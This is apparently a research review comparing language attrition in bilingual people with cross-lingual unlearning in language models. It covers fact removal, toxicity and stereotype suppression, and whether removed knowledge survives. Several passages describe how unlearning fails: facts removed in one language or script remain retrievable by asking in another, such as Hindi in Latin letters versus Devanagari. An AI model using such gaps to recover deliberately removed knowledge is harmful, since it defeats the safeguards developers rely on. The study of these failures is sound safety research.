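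Cognates also seem to last longer in foreign languages, but part of the reason may be that people learn them better to begin with. *Foreign language vocabulary learning* reviews experiments that retested people a week after they had learned new words, and reports substantial effects of cognate status. In *Language Difficulty and Prior Learning Influence Foreign Vocabulary Acquisition*, people spent four weeks learning invented words, some of which resembled words in a language they knew. They generally remembered the familiar-looking words better. But among the words they had fully learned during training, they later recalled the unfamiliar-looking ones more accurately. Cognates can therefore seem more resistant to forgetting because people learned them better. This is less of a problem for the German students, who had known the German words since childhood.

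The benefit can outlast the use of the other language. *Traces of An Early Learned Second Language in Discontinued Bilingualism* tested Portuguese speakers who had learned French early in life but no longer used it. In Portuguese fluency tasks, they favoured words with French cognates more than monolinguals did, although both groups produced the same number of words. Learning French seems to have strengthened the Portuguese words that resemble French ones.

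Similar words can also interfere with each other. In *Cognate costs in bilingual speech production*, English-dominant bilinguals were slower to name pictures in Welsh when the Welsh and English words were cognates. Welsh-dominant and balanced bilinguals were generally faster with cognates. But all groups, in both languages, took longer to name an unrelated picture if the previous picture's name had been a cognate. One explanation is that saying a cognate takes extra control, which slows the next word. These are delays within an experiment rather than forgetting, so they don't contradict the results from Spain, but they suggest that resemblance helps and interferes at the same time.

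There is reasonable evidence that similarity protects individual words from being forgotten, but only weak evidence that people forget less when the languages themselves are closely related. The Portuguese speakers who had switched to Dutch or French showed very little interference from either. Related languages have many words that match only partly, such as "table" and the Dutch "tafel", and Mickan and colleagues suggest comparing these near-cognates with non-cognates. If near-cognates interfere with each other more than unrelated words do, closely related languages could cause more forgetting overall, even though identical cognates are safe.

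### Grammar, sounds and writing systems in models

Farashah and colleagues compared how far removal spread among their ten languages with three measures of distance from URIEL, a database of languages' structural features. The more two languages differed in syntax, the more of an answer's probability survived in one after the answer was removed in the other. This correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on the unlearning method. The correlation was weaker for differences in sound inventory (0.22 to 0.30) and for differences in other features of the sound system (0.12 to 0.17), where it was not statistically significant.

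Differences in syntax account for about an eighth to a sixth of the variation between language pairs (the squared correlations are 0.12 to 0.16). The tendency is probably real, but it is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Those levels were calculated as if the 90 pairs were independent, but every distance appears twice, once for each direction, and each language appears in 18 pairs.

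Distances also can't explain why removal spreads further in one direction than the other. Removal in Farsi left Arabic answers at 0.31 of their former probability, while removal in Arabic hardly affected Farsi. Farsi is more closely related to English than to Arabic, but it uses the Arabic script and has borrowed many Arabic words. None of the three measures covers script or shared vocabulary, so some of the effect attributed to syntax may come from one or both of these.

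Xiang and colleagues chose their five languages partly to separate language family from script. English and German are both Indo-European and use the Latin script. Turkish shares only the script with them, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The table rearranges their results for Qwen2.5-7B when it had learned the facts in one language. Each entry gives the language the facts were removed in and the points lost in the language they were learned in.

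| Facts learned in | Same family and script | Same script only | Same family only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | German 17 ± 7 | Turkish 16 ± 13 | Russian 13 ± 6 | Chinese 7 ± 9 |
| German | English 41 ± 8 | Turkish 8 ± 9 | Russian 10 ± 2 | Chinese 3 ± 3 |
| Turkish | | English 55 ± 8, German 29 ± 1 | | Russian 16 ± 4, Chinese 17 ± 6 |
| Russian | | | English 10 ± 3, German 11 ± 3 | Turkish 3 ± 1, Chinese 6 ± 3 |

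In every row, a language lost the least when removal was done in a language that shared neither its family nor its script. Comparing within a row avoids the problem that Turkish facts were unusually easy to disturb. Turkish lost more after removal in German, which shares its script, than in Russian or Chinese, and this is the clearest evidence that script matters. The clearest evidence for family is that Russian lost more after removal in German or English than in Turkish. But the ranges in the English row all overlap, and Chinese is the only language tested that shares neither family nor script with English or German, so something else about Chinese could explain the results for those two languages.

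Lu and Koehn found much less benefit from relatedness. They took models that had learned false news in one language and removed it in a related one, testing eight pairs such as German and Dutch, French and Spanish, and Urdu and Hindi. Removal in Dutch cut false answers to 100 German questions by 27, while removal in Hindi cut those in Urdu by only 3. Each model had given at least 60 false answers in the language of the false news before removal, so even removal in Dutch eliminated less than half. When the false news was in Simplified Chinese, removing it in Traditional Chinese significantly increased false answers to questions in low-resource languages.

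Script might explain the contrast between German and Urdu. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, whereas German and Dutch both use Latin letters. However, this explanation is after the fact and based on two pairs. Some of Lu and Koehn's other pairs, such as Armenian and Greek, are only distantly related. Their results are better evidence that removal in a related language is unreliable than that relatedness has no effect.

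### A test with 174 combinations of language and script

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested far more languages. Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little training text, and draws its facts from TOFU and a second collection. They taught the facts to three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B), with a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages. They then removed some of the facts from each copy in the language it had learned them in.

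They also controlled for how thorough the removal was, which matters because a harsher removal in one language can look like stronger spread from it. Let $p_{FT}$ be the average probability of the correct answers before removal, $p_U$ the probability afterwards, and $p_O$ the probability in a model that never saw the facts. The share of access that remains is

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

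For example, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, then $R = 0.25$, and removal has taken the model three-quarters of the way to never having learned the facts. Skow and colleagues tested the models frequently during unlearning, and compared the other languages using the first version in which removal was at least 95 percent complete in the language of removal.

They used three methods: gradient difference; SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization; and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set at one layer. The table gives the percentage removed, except in the last column.

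| Method | Learning language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97 | 91 | 82 | 49 |
| Gradient difference | 100 | 96 | 111 | 26 |
| RMU | 100 | 91 | 64 | 75 |

The three methods therefore did almost equally well in the learning language but differed greatly elsewhere. The figure of 111 means that gradient difference made the answers less probable than in a model that had never learned them, which looks more like damage than clean forgetting. For the other two methods, removal carried over more when only the question changed language. This is what one would expect if shared form exposes a fact to removal, because the answer was still the same text that training had penalized.

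Removing facts in one language left much more access to them in other languages when the model had learned them in several. Skow and colleagues taught each model the facts in sets of six languages, then used SimNPO to remove them in one language at a time. On average, this removed only 13 to 28 percent of the access in the other five, compared with 82 percent when the model had learned the facts in one language. The copies of a fact learned in other languages seem to survive even when those languages are related to the one used for removal.

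Comparing the sets of six languages gives the best evidence that script matters separately from family. One set was English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese, which belong to five families but all use Latin letters. Another was English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, which include three Indo-European languages but use several scripts. After removal in three of the six languages, the average percentage of access left in the other three was as follows.

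| Set of languages | Aya | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in Latin script | 25 | 33 | 35 |
| Several scripts | 41 | 42 | 54 |

Removal spread further within the Latin-script set in all three models, even though its languages are less closely related. The sets differ in other ways, and languages with the same script also tend to share names, numbers and borrowed words. The wider spread might come from those overlaps rather than from the alphabet itself.

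### Removing facts in Hindi written two ways

Comparing one language in two scripts avoids most of these problems. Skow and colleagues tested unlearning with Hindi questions written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, with the answers always in Devanagari. One question was about the genre of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera. After unlearning with the Latin-script version, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin script, and from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

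The pattern held over 16 runs and in both directions. Skow and colleagues measured how much removal raised the negative log-probability of the answer. The increase was larger when training and testing used the same script than when they used different ones, by 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 6.05 is a factor of about 420 in probability.

Unlearning made the answer unlikely after one version of the question, but the model could still produce it after the other. Both versions have the same grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, so sharing these is not enough to make removal spread. More surprisingly, penalizing exactly the same answer is not enough either.

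This result is hard to reconcile with the averages for SimNPO and RMU, where removal remained 91 percent complete when the question was in a different language. The difference may be due to the amount of training, since the Hindi runs all stopped after 100 updates, whereas the main experiment continued until removal was nearly complete, up to a limit of 400. The model may also have learned to refuse a recognisable kind of input, because Hindi in Latin letters is easy to tell apart from ordinary Hindi. The Hindi case shows that changing the script alone can defeat removal, though this may not be typical.

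Even within English, the effect of unlearning depended partly on how the request was worded. After unlearning, one correct answer had a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was a reordered question.

### Predicting spread from internal similarity

A model's own representations might predict spread better than a database of grammatical features. Skow and colleagues use these representations in a method called COVER, which chooses the languages in which to remove a fact when using all of them would be too resource-intensive or harmful. In their sets of six languages, after removal in English alone, 55 percent of answers still fully revealed the information and 3 percent were gibberish. After removal in all six, full leaks fell to 14 percent but gibberish rose to 17 percent.

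COVER measures whether the model represents a question and its translation alike. Take the Hindi version of a question about an author's birthplace. COVER compares the model's internal state after reading it with the states after reading several Nepali questions, one of which is the correct translation. If $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ is the similarity between question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the model's layers, the score for one question is

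$$\delta_{s \to t}(i) = a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

The first term is the similarity to the correct translation, and the second is the similarity to the closest wrong question. The subtraction matters because a model's internal states can be similar even for unrelated questions, as Xiang and colleagues also observed. Averaging over questions gives a score $M_{s \to t}$ for each pair of languages. All the questions come from the retain set, so calculating the score doesn't require translating the forgotten facts.

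For a set $S$ of languages chosen for removal, each remaining language $t$ gets the score of its best match in the set:

$$c_t(S) = \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

The simplest version of COVER picks the set with the highest average $c_t$ over the remaining languages. The full version also uses features such as the coverage of the worst-covered language, with weights learned from earlier unlearning runs. On new sets of facts, COVER reduced the access left in the untreated languages by 7.8 to 27.3 percent compared with the average over all possible choices of three languages.

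These gains are useful, but 27 to 45 percent of the access remained in the three untreated languages. The smallest gain, for Llama, was 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.9 over five runs. For Aya and Qwen, the full version chose the same languages as the simplest one, so the learned weights added nothing. On real news articles with human translations, the gains were only 6.1 percent for Aya and 2.6 percent for Qwen when prompts started at the beginning of an article, and smaller when they started in the middle.

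COVER's choices also show why closely related languages can be a poor group to remove. Hindi and Nepali are related and both use Devanagari. In a set that also contained English, Arabic, Hausa and Swahili, they were the worst pair to remove in all three models, leaving 77 to 93 percent of the access in the other four languages. Removing one may have much the same effect as removing the other. But Nepali was also the worst single language in two of the models, and in another set, two models had Arabic and Japanese, which are unrelated, as the worst pair. Overlap therefore isn't the only reason for a bad choice.

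For Llama, the three languages that worked best individually were English, Spanish and Chinese. Using COVER's selection of English, Arabic and Japanese instead reduced full leaks from 32 to 26 percent. Aya showed a similar improvement, but Qwen showed none. Relatedness helps predict which languages a removal will reach, so someone trying to reach many different languages has a reason to choose ones that aren't closely related.

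### Why similarity can protect or expose

Similarity between languages has opposite effects in people and models, perhaps because they lose language in different ways. An emigrant practises one language without trying to suppress anything in the other, whereas unlearning directly penalizes one language. The following argument is inferred from how models train, and no experiment has established it in people.

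Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be a model's losses on the same fact in languages A and B, so that a lower loss means better recall. A small step of ordinary training on B, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss on A by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

If the same changes to the weights would help in both languages, the dot product is positive and practice in B improves recall in A. Gradient ascent on B reverses the direction of those changes, so it makes recall in A worse. Languages that share more grammar, spelling or vocabulary should usually have a larger dot product, so practice or removal in one should have a larger effect on the other.

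The dot product is negative when "table" and "mesa" compete. Near-cognates could both help each other and compete. Spanish "nación" and Portuguese "nação" begin alike, so practice with one may help a model start the other but then make it more likely to produce the wrong ending.

Skow and colleagues tried something close to this calculation. They measured how well the gradients of different languages aligned. During unlearning, they gave more weight to languages whose gradients better matched those of the untreated languages. For Qwen, with removal in English, Arabic and Japanese, full leaks across all six languages fell from 34 to 30 percent. Swapping the Arabic and Japanese weights still gave 31 percent, so the exact alignment can't have mattered much. For Llama, leaks also fell, but gibberish rose from 6 to 18 percent.

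One earlier result fits the argument less well. When Luo and colleagues continued training small models on English alone, French and Turkish both declined quickly, although French is much closer to English and should have been better protected. But they weren't comparing degrees of relatedness, and they measured how often the model produced a language at all, which may depend little on shared vocabulary.

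Researchers could test this directly by teaching a model invented facts in Portuguese, Spanish and Japanese, then giving one copy more practice with them in Portuguese and making another copy unlearn them in Portuguese. If the argument is right, both the gain from practice and the loss from unlearning should be larger when the model is tested in Spanish than in Japanese. Researchers could also make some of the answers identical in all three languages, such as a prize name in Latin letters, to separate the effects of shared form and shared grammar.

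The equivalent test in people would use deliberate suppression instead of practice. German–Spanish bilinguals could learn to associate one cue with "elefante" and another with "mariposa", then try to keep the Spanish words out of mind whenever they saw the cues. Later, the experimenters would use new cues to ask for the German words. If the kind of pressure explains the difference between people and models, suppression should impair recall of "Elefant" more than recall of "Schmetterling", the reverse of what happened to the students in Spain. If recall of "Elefant" is still impaired less, something more fundamental must explain the difference.

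## Facts, grammar and general dispositions

Most of the removal experiments so far have targeted single facts, such as which prize an invented author won. Engineers often want to remove something broader, like a tendency to insult people, and a broad disposition may not spread between languages the way a fact does. Attrition in bilinguals is a loose parallel, since it can affect individual words or general patterns of grammar.

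### What people lose first

According to *When the Second Language Takes the Lead*, researchers typically detect attrition in vocabulary, but their findings on grammar are mixed. Gallo and colleagues also consider vocabulary one of the most vulnerable parts of a language, especially words that people learned late. They suggest that the native sound system holds up better because children learn it early, although some attriters develop a foreign-sounding accent in their first language.

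Grammar doesn't erode evenly either. Under the Interface Hypothesis, which Köpke and Genevska-Hanke describe, purely structural rules resist attrition, but choices that also depend on context are vulnerable. Pronouns are a common test case. Italian speakers, unlike English speakers, can leave out subject pronouns, so "è partito" on its own means "he left". Including the pronoun usually adds emphasis or signals a change of subject.

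Tsimpli, Sorace and colleagues (2004), in *First language attrition and syntactic subjects*, tested 20 Italians who had lived in Britain for at least six years, spoke near-native English and still used Italian regularly. They compared them with 20 people in Italy who knew little or no English. Participants read Italian sentences in which, for example, an old woman greets a girl "quando lei attraversa la strada" (when she crosses the street), and chose the pictures that matched. The table shows how often they took "lei" to mean the old woman.

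| | Living in Italy | Living in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| With the pronoun "lei" | 8% | 21% |
| Without a pronoun | 51% | 70% |

The emigrants were less likely to treat "lei" as a change of subject, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also predicted no change in sentences without a pronoun, but the difference between the groups was larger there than in sentences with "lei". The gap between the two rows is about the same in both groups (43 and 49 points), so the emigrants may simply have become more likely to pick the old woman, with or without the pronoun.

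Tsimpli and colleagues also tested Greek speakers, but they reported results for only one of the two languages on each task, partly because some effects were significant in only one. They found no link between the degree of attrition and how long people had lived in Britain. The study provides modest evidence that this part of grammar changes and weaker evidence about why it does.

Spanish speakers can leave out pronouns too. *What is the source of L1 attrition?* (Chamorro, Sorace and Sturt, 2015) used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to only one of the people mentioned. In "La madre saludó a las chicas cuando ella cruzaba" (the mother greeted the girls when she crossed), "ella" has to mean the mother. This sounds odd because readers expect the pronoun to refer to someone other than the subject. If several mothers greet one girl, "ella" means the girl and the sentence sounds more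 natural.

The participants were three groups of 24 Spaniards in Britain: recent arrivals, people who had lived there for at least five years, and similar long-term residents who had just spent about 13 days in Spain hearing only Spanish. An eye-tracker recorded how long they looked at "ella cruzaba", and they then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for naturalness. The table compares the odd sentences with the natural ones.

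| | Recent arrivals | Long-term residents | Residents just back from Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time on first reading | 77 ms | 22 ms | 53 ms |
| Extra time in total | 206 ms | 118 ms | 285 ms |
| Reduction in rating | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The long-term residents slowed down only a little on first reading, yet they marked the odd sentences down at least as much as the other groups did. They apparently still knew the rule but applied it more slowly.

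The visit to Spain may have partly reversed this, but the evidence is thin. The residents who had just returned did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Chamorro and colleagues also tested each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone recovering. Even the difference between recent arrivals and long-term residents was significant only when the researchers averaged each participant's results over the sentences, not when they averaged each sentence's results over the participants.

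First-language grammar seems most at risk when it competes with a similar feature in the second language. *L1 grammatical attrition through the acquisition of competing L2 discourse features* calls this a well-supported finding and gives the example of the Turkish pronoun "o". In "Burak thinks that he is smart", the English "he" can mean Burak, but "o" in the Turkish version can't. Turkish emigrants to North America began to interpret "o" more like "he". Their interpretation of omitted pronouns and of "kendisi", a pronoun with no English counterpart, didn't change.

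Competition with English can't explain everything, however. Chamorro and colleagues point out that bilinguals whose languages both allow omitted pronouns also extend their use of explicit ones. The effort of managing any two languages may be partly responsible.

### Grammar that two languages share

Bilinguals seem to use some of the same stored grammar for both languages. In *Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?*, Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp (2004) had Spanish–English bilinguals take turns describing pictures. After hearing a passive sentence in Spanish, they were more likely to use a passive in English. This effect, called structural priming, probably occurs because the Spanish sentence activates a pattern that the speakers also use to build English ones. Priming can even carry over a pattern that the other language forbids, as when bilingual children who had heard French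 examples put Dutch adjectives after the noun.

A bilingual's languages probably share meanings most, followed by grammatical patterns that happen to match. They share word forms least, apart from cognates, and word forms are also what people tend to lose first. This would make sense if using a second language keeps the shared parts in practice. An Italian who speaks English all day still uses the concept of a table and the usual order of subject, verb and object, but not the word "tavolo".

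That explanation is an inference, and frequency could account for much of the same pattern. People need basic grammar in every sentence, whereas they may need a particular word only a few times a year. Structural priming studies also test the effects of activating a grammatical structure, so they don't show whether suppressing passives in Spanish would make them harder to produce in English.

### Training against toxic text in English

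Models trained on two languages also appear to share some grammar across both, but the closest experiments on suppressing a general disposition have dealt with toxicity and stereotypes. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO with 24,576 English examples, each containing a prompt, a toxic continuation to avoid and a harmless one to prefer. They then gave the models prompts meant to provoke toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. An automatic classifier scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

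| Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion weights) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These are averages over the 17 languages. The effect was weaker in the four larger models, but this may be due to how they were trained rather than their size. Li and colleagues adjusted every weight in the two smaller models, but to save computing power they trained the larger ones through small add-on modules with less than 2 percent as many adjustable weights.

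General damage probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. The continuations became somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' continuations also became less varied. But the larger BLOOM model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

Li and colleagues explain the spread by looking at individual units in mGPT's feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. Leaving out some details, such a layer computes

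$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $x$ is the representation that enters the layer. Each unit $j$ has a vector $k_j$ that detects a pattern in $x$, and a vector $v_j$ that makes certain words more likely. The function $g$ converts the strength of the match into the unit's activation, which determines how much of $v_j$ the layer adds.

To find the relevant units, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's internal states. They picked the 100 units whose $v_j$ best matched the pattern the classifier had learned for toxicity, then kept the 36 that were active after toxic English prompts. Some of these units promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of both the English word "propaganda" and the beginning of its Russian equivalent. The units also tended to respond to toxic prompts in many languages.

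When the researchers turned down these 36 of the model's 196,608 units by hand, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English also made the units less active in every language. If the same unit detects hostility in Spanish and English and promotes hostile words in both, damping it in one language should make the model less toxic in the other.

The intervention is good evidence that these units help produce toxic text in many languages. It doesn't show that DPO worked mainly through them, because the training changed all of mGPT's weights. Li and colleagues used English data to find the units, so they could have missed any that respond only to insults in Korean.

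### Where the effect is weaker

Training in English reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others, and accuracy on a test called bilingual sentence retrieval accounted for about half of the variation. Li and colleagues took mGPT's internal representation of a sentence in another language and checked whether the closest English sentence was its translation. They did this with 200 toxic prompts and averaged the accuracy over the model's layers. This average had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity.

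Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls. Of those four, only Czech uses the same script as English. But mGPT was trained on less text in all four than in the other languages, so script may matter less here than how well the model learned each language.

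Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, got much less consistent results with a simpler method. They trained models on 300 inoffensive sentences in one language, without any toxic examples to avoid, and tested them in several others. For the model Aya-Expanse-8B, the average toxicity score, out of 100, fell from 23 to about 13 after training in Spanish and 14 after German, but rose to 31 after Chinese and 33 after Hindi. The effect of training in English is unclear because the score fell by 2.34 points according to the paper's text but rose by 1.97 according to its table, which gives 2.34 as the fall for Arabic.

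Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to script and to each language's share of the original training data. Their table supports this only in part. Training in Spanish lowered toxicity by 55 percent in German and by 30 to 35 percent in Arabic, Russian and Hindi, but by 57 percent in Amharic, which has its own script. We can't learn much about spread from the failures after training in Hindi, because that training made the model more toxic in Hindi itself, so there was no improvement to pass on to other languages.

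The contrast with DPO suggests that the training method affects how well suppression carries over between languages. DPO directly penalizes toxic continuations, while training on inoffensive sentences only gives the model more examples of inoffensive text. Even general dispositions don't always spread widely, since training to refuse harmful requests has carried over unevenly from English to other languages.

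### Removing stereotypes

Farashah and colleagues compare facts and dispositions most directly, because they removed both from the same kind of model in the same ten languages. The dispositions were stereotypes about nationalities, which they turned into multiple-choice questions. One question described a person as wealthy and asked where the person was from, with the options South Korean (the stereotype), Liberian, Algerian, Cocos Island and "Unknown". Training penalized the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown".

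After training in English, the model chose stereotyped answers substantially less often in all ten languages, and "Unknown" more often. Negative preference optimization gave similar results. Removing facts in English had affected the other languages much less evenly. Training in a language other than English often reduced stereotyping in the other languages too, but the size of the reduction varied considerably.

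Some of this may not be a specific removal spreading between languages. The model's answers in Japanese became much more neutral almost regardless of the training language, and it also became worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text. Farashah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare how far the effect spread because the model was more biased in some languages than others to begin with.

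### Whether the difference is really about dispositions

Li and colleagues' results suggest a reason why dispositions spread further than facts. A model can use the same few units for hostility towards almost anyone, but it has to store specific information to give Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. The experiments differ in many other ways, however, so this may not be the main reason.

One difference is the breadth of the training data. Li and colleagues used more than 24,000 examples of toxic text, while Farashah and colleagues removed facts using 40 questions about two authors. A model can change its answers to 40 questions by adjusting to their particular names and wording. Such adjustments won't work for thousands of varied prompts, so training on those is more likely to change something general.

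The retain sets differ too. When engineers remove facts about two authors, they also train the model to keep answering very similar questions about the other 198. This discourages broad changes, such as refusing to discuss any writer. Li and colleagues didn't train their models to preserve any kind of toxic text. The stereotype experiment's only protection was a penalty for changing the model's answers to general questions, and it didn't train the model to keep answering similar questions about nationality.

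A ready substitute could also have made stereotypes easier to remove. The model only had to learn to pick "Unknown", which was available in every language. Farashah and colleagues found that without the penalty, it tended to give neutral answers even to unrelated questions. This looks more like a general preference for "Unknown" than the loss of particular stereotypes. But having a substitute doesn't ensure that removal spreads to other languages. Xiang and colleagues rewarded refusals when they removed facts from Qwen in English, yet its Chinese score fell by only 8 points out of 100. A fixed substitute also can't explain the results for toxicity, where the preferred continuations were varied text.

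The measures may also exaggerate the contrast. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer a probability of 0.45 and "Unknown" 0.40. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model's choice changes completely, although the stereotyped answer has lost only a ninth of its probability. On Farashah and colleagues' measure for facts, the same change would give a ratio of about 0.89, which looks like very little forgetting. The toxicity results depend less on a cut-off, since mGPT's average score also fell, from 0.121 to 0.028.

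Finally, the model learned the invented facts during brief fine-tuning, but probably picked up its stereotypes from huge amounts of text in many languages. The longer training may have given it more opportunity to represent the stereotypes in a form shared across languages. Harsher removal is a less likely explanation, because Farashah and colleagues made one pass through the stereotype data, compared with five through the facts, and used a quarter of the learning rate. But the stereotype data may have been much larger, so removing the stereotypes could still have involved more training in total.

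Breadth and the retain sets seem the most serious alternative explanations, and an experiment could control for both. Researchers could teach a model, in several languages, to be rude about people from two invented towns, and teach it an equal number of facts about invented authors. They would then use the same method to remove, in English only, the rudeness about one town and the facts about half the authors, while training the model to keep the rest. If the loss of rudeness still spread to other languages more than the loss of facts did, the difference would be much harder to attribute to the training data.

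## Whether the knowledge is lost or only harder to reach

Most of the experiments so far measured what people or models still produce. Someone who can no longer say "table" may have lost access to the word, so that it remains in memory but she can't retrieve it, or she may have lost it from storage and would have to learn it again as if it were new. For models, the equivalent terms are suppression and erasure. The distinction matters for spread because two languages could share a stored fact but reach it by different routes. Blocking one route would leave the other open, but erasing the fact would remove it from both languages.

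### How to test for surviving knowledge

The simplest test is recognition. Someone who can't name a picture may still pick the right word from a list, which shows that she has it stored. Relearning is more sensitive, because it can reveal knowledge of words that people don't even recognise. Researchers express the result as savings, a measure that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of the 1880s:

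$$\text{savings} = \frac{n_{new} - n_{old}}{n_{new}}$$

Here $n_{new}$ is the number of practice rounds a person needs to learn new words, and $n_{old}$ is the number needed to relearn comparable words they have forgotten. If new words take ten rounds and forgotten ones take six, the savings are 40 percent. Researchers can also look in brain activity, or in a model's internal states, for traces that would be absent if the material had never been learned.

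A positive result on any of these tests shows that some of the knowledge has survived, but a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak to detect it.

For models, Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck draw a related distinction in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* between behavioural forgetting, where a model fails a particular set of test questions, and information inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by any of a specified range of methods. They argue that testing can support a claim of inaccessibility but never certify it. In one example, Llama 3 unlearns 20 invented authors in English. It then passes TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but fails it in Hindi written in Devanagari.

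### Relearning forgotten words

Forgotten foreign words seem to be easier to relearn than new words are to learn, an effect called savings. *In Search of Yesterday's Words* (de Bot and Stoessel, 2000) found savings in two Germans who had learned Dutch as children in the Netherlands and had hardly used it for almost thirty years. *Savings in the Relearning of Second Language Vocabulary* (Hansen, Umeda and McKinney, 2002) found the same effect in a much larger group of former missionaries who had once spoken Japanese or Korean.

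These results fit the view that attrition is mostly a problem of access. But savings on a list of words don't show that every word has survived. A person who remembers how Dutch words tend to sound might relearn the whole list a little faster, including words she had completely lost.

### Adoptees and their birth languages

The most extreme cases are people who stopped hearing their first language as children. Their loss may not count as attrition, but it is a good test of whether any knowledge of a language survives decades without use.

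Eight adults in France who had been adopted from Korea between the ages of 3 and 8 couldn't recognise Korean sentences, and brain scans showed no response specific to Korean (Pallier et al., 2003, *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*). They also did no better than other French people at choosing the Korean translation of a French word.

Two later studies did find traces. Pierce and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the Unconscious Maintenance of a Lost First Language*, scanned girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China at an average age of about 13 months. The girls had heard no Chinese for an average of more than 12 years. Chinese distinguishes words by pitch patterns called tones. When the girls compared tones, they used an area on the left side of the brain, as Chinese–French bilinguals did. French speakers with no experience of Chinese used an area on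 the right.

In *Early Phonology Revealed by International Adoptees' Birth Language Retention*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) studied relearning by training 29 Dutch-speaking adults, adopted from Korea as small children, to distinguish three kinds of Korean consonant that Dutch speakers find hard to tell apart. The adoptees learned faster than 29 matched Dutch speakers, although they had no conscious knowledge of Korean.

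| | Pallier and colleagues | Pierce and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at adoption | 3 to 8 years | About 13 months | 3 to 5 months, or at least 17 months |
| Material | Sentences and words | Tones | Consonants |
| Test | Recognition and brain scans | Brain scans | Speed of learning |
| Trace of birth language | None found | Yes | Yes |

The adoptees in Pallier and colleagues' study had spoken Korean for years, so insufficient early exposure can't explain why they showed no trace of it. The study included only eight adoptees and could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested their ability to recognise words and sentences, which they may really have lost, while the later studies tested sensitivity to individual sounds.

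Training seems to matter as well. Ventureyra, Pallier and Yoo (2004) tested Korean adoptees in France on Korean consonants without training them, and found no advantage over other French speakers. The advantage that Choi and colleagues found was in how quickly adoptees learned. A trace of the language may therefore be too weak to help someone on a first attempt but strong enough to speed up relearning.

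Hearing Korean or Chinese as a baby may permanently tune a person's hearing to certain sounds without preserving a single word, so the positive results don't mean that adoptees still have their birth language stored. A fact such as an author's birthplace is more like a word than a sound category, so the savings seen when people relearn foreign vocabulary are the closer human parallel to unlearning.

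### What changes inside an unlearned model

Xiang and colleagues looked for traces of the knowledge inside Qwen by asking it the same question in two languages. At each layer, they measured how closely the model's internal states at the end of the two versions pointed in the same direction. Before unlearning, the states for English questions and their translations stayed closely aligned through most of the layers, then diverged near the final layer as the model prepared to answer in a particular language.

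Unlearning hardly changed this pattern in the early and middle layers. Comparing the same question before and after unlearning also showed little change in the first two-thirds of the layers, with most of it near the end. For Chinese, the change came in somewhat earlier layers than for the other languages. Qwen therefore seems to process a question about a forgotten author much as it did before unlearning, and to differ mainly when it produces the answer.

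The prompting experiment supports this. When Qwen had learned about the authors in Turkish, it could barely answer English questions about them, but its score rose by 33 points when Xiang and colleagues told it to reply in Turkish. So the model could retrieve facts it had learned in Turkish when asked in English, even though it usually failed to express them in English. This helps explain why English training could damage Turkish answers so badly.

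However, similarity between internal states is an imprecise measure. Even unrelated questions score highly on it, and a small difference in direction might be enough to encode a fact. Xiang and colleagues also found that the unlearned model's internal states stayed far from those of the original Qwen, which had never seen the authors, and took this as a sign that the knowledge had survived. This is weak evidence, because the unlearned model was supposed to forget only two authors and remember the other 198. Its states should therefore differ from the original Qwen's even if it had completely lost the two. A model that had learned only the 198 would have been a better comparison.

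### Restoring the answers

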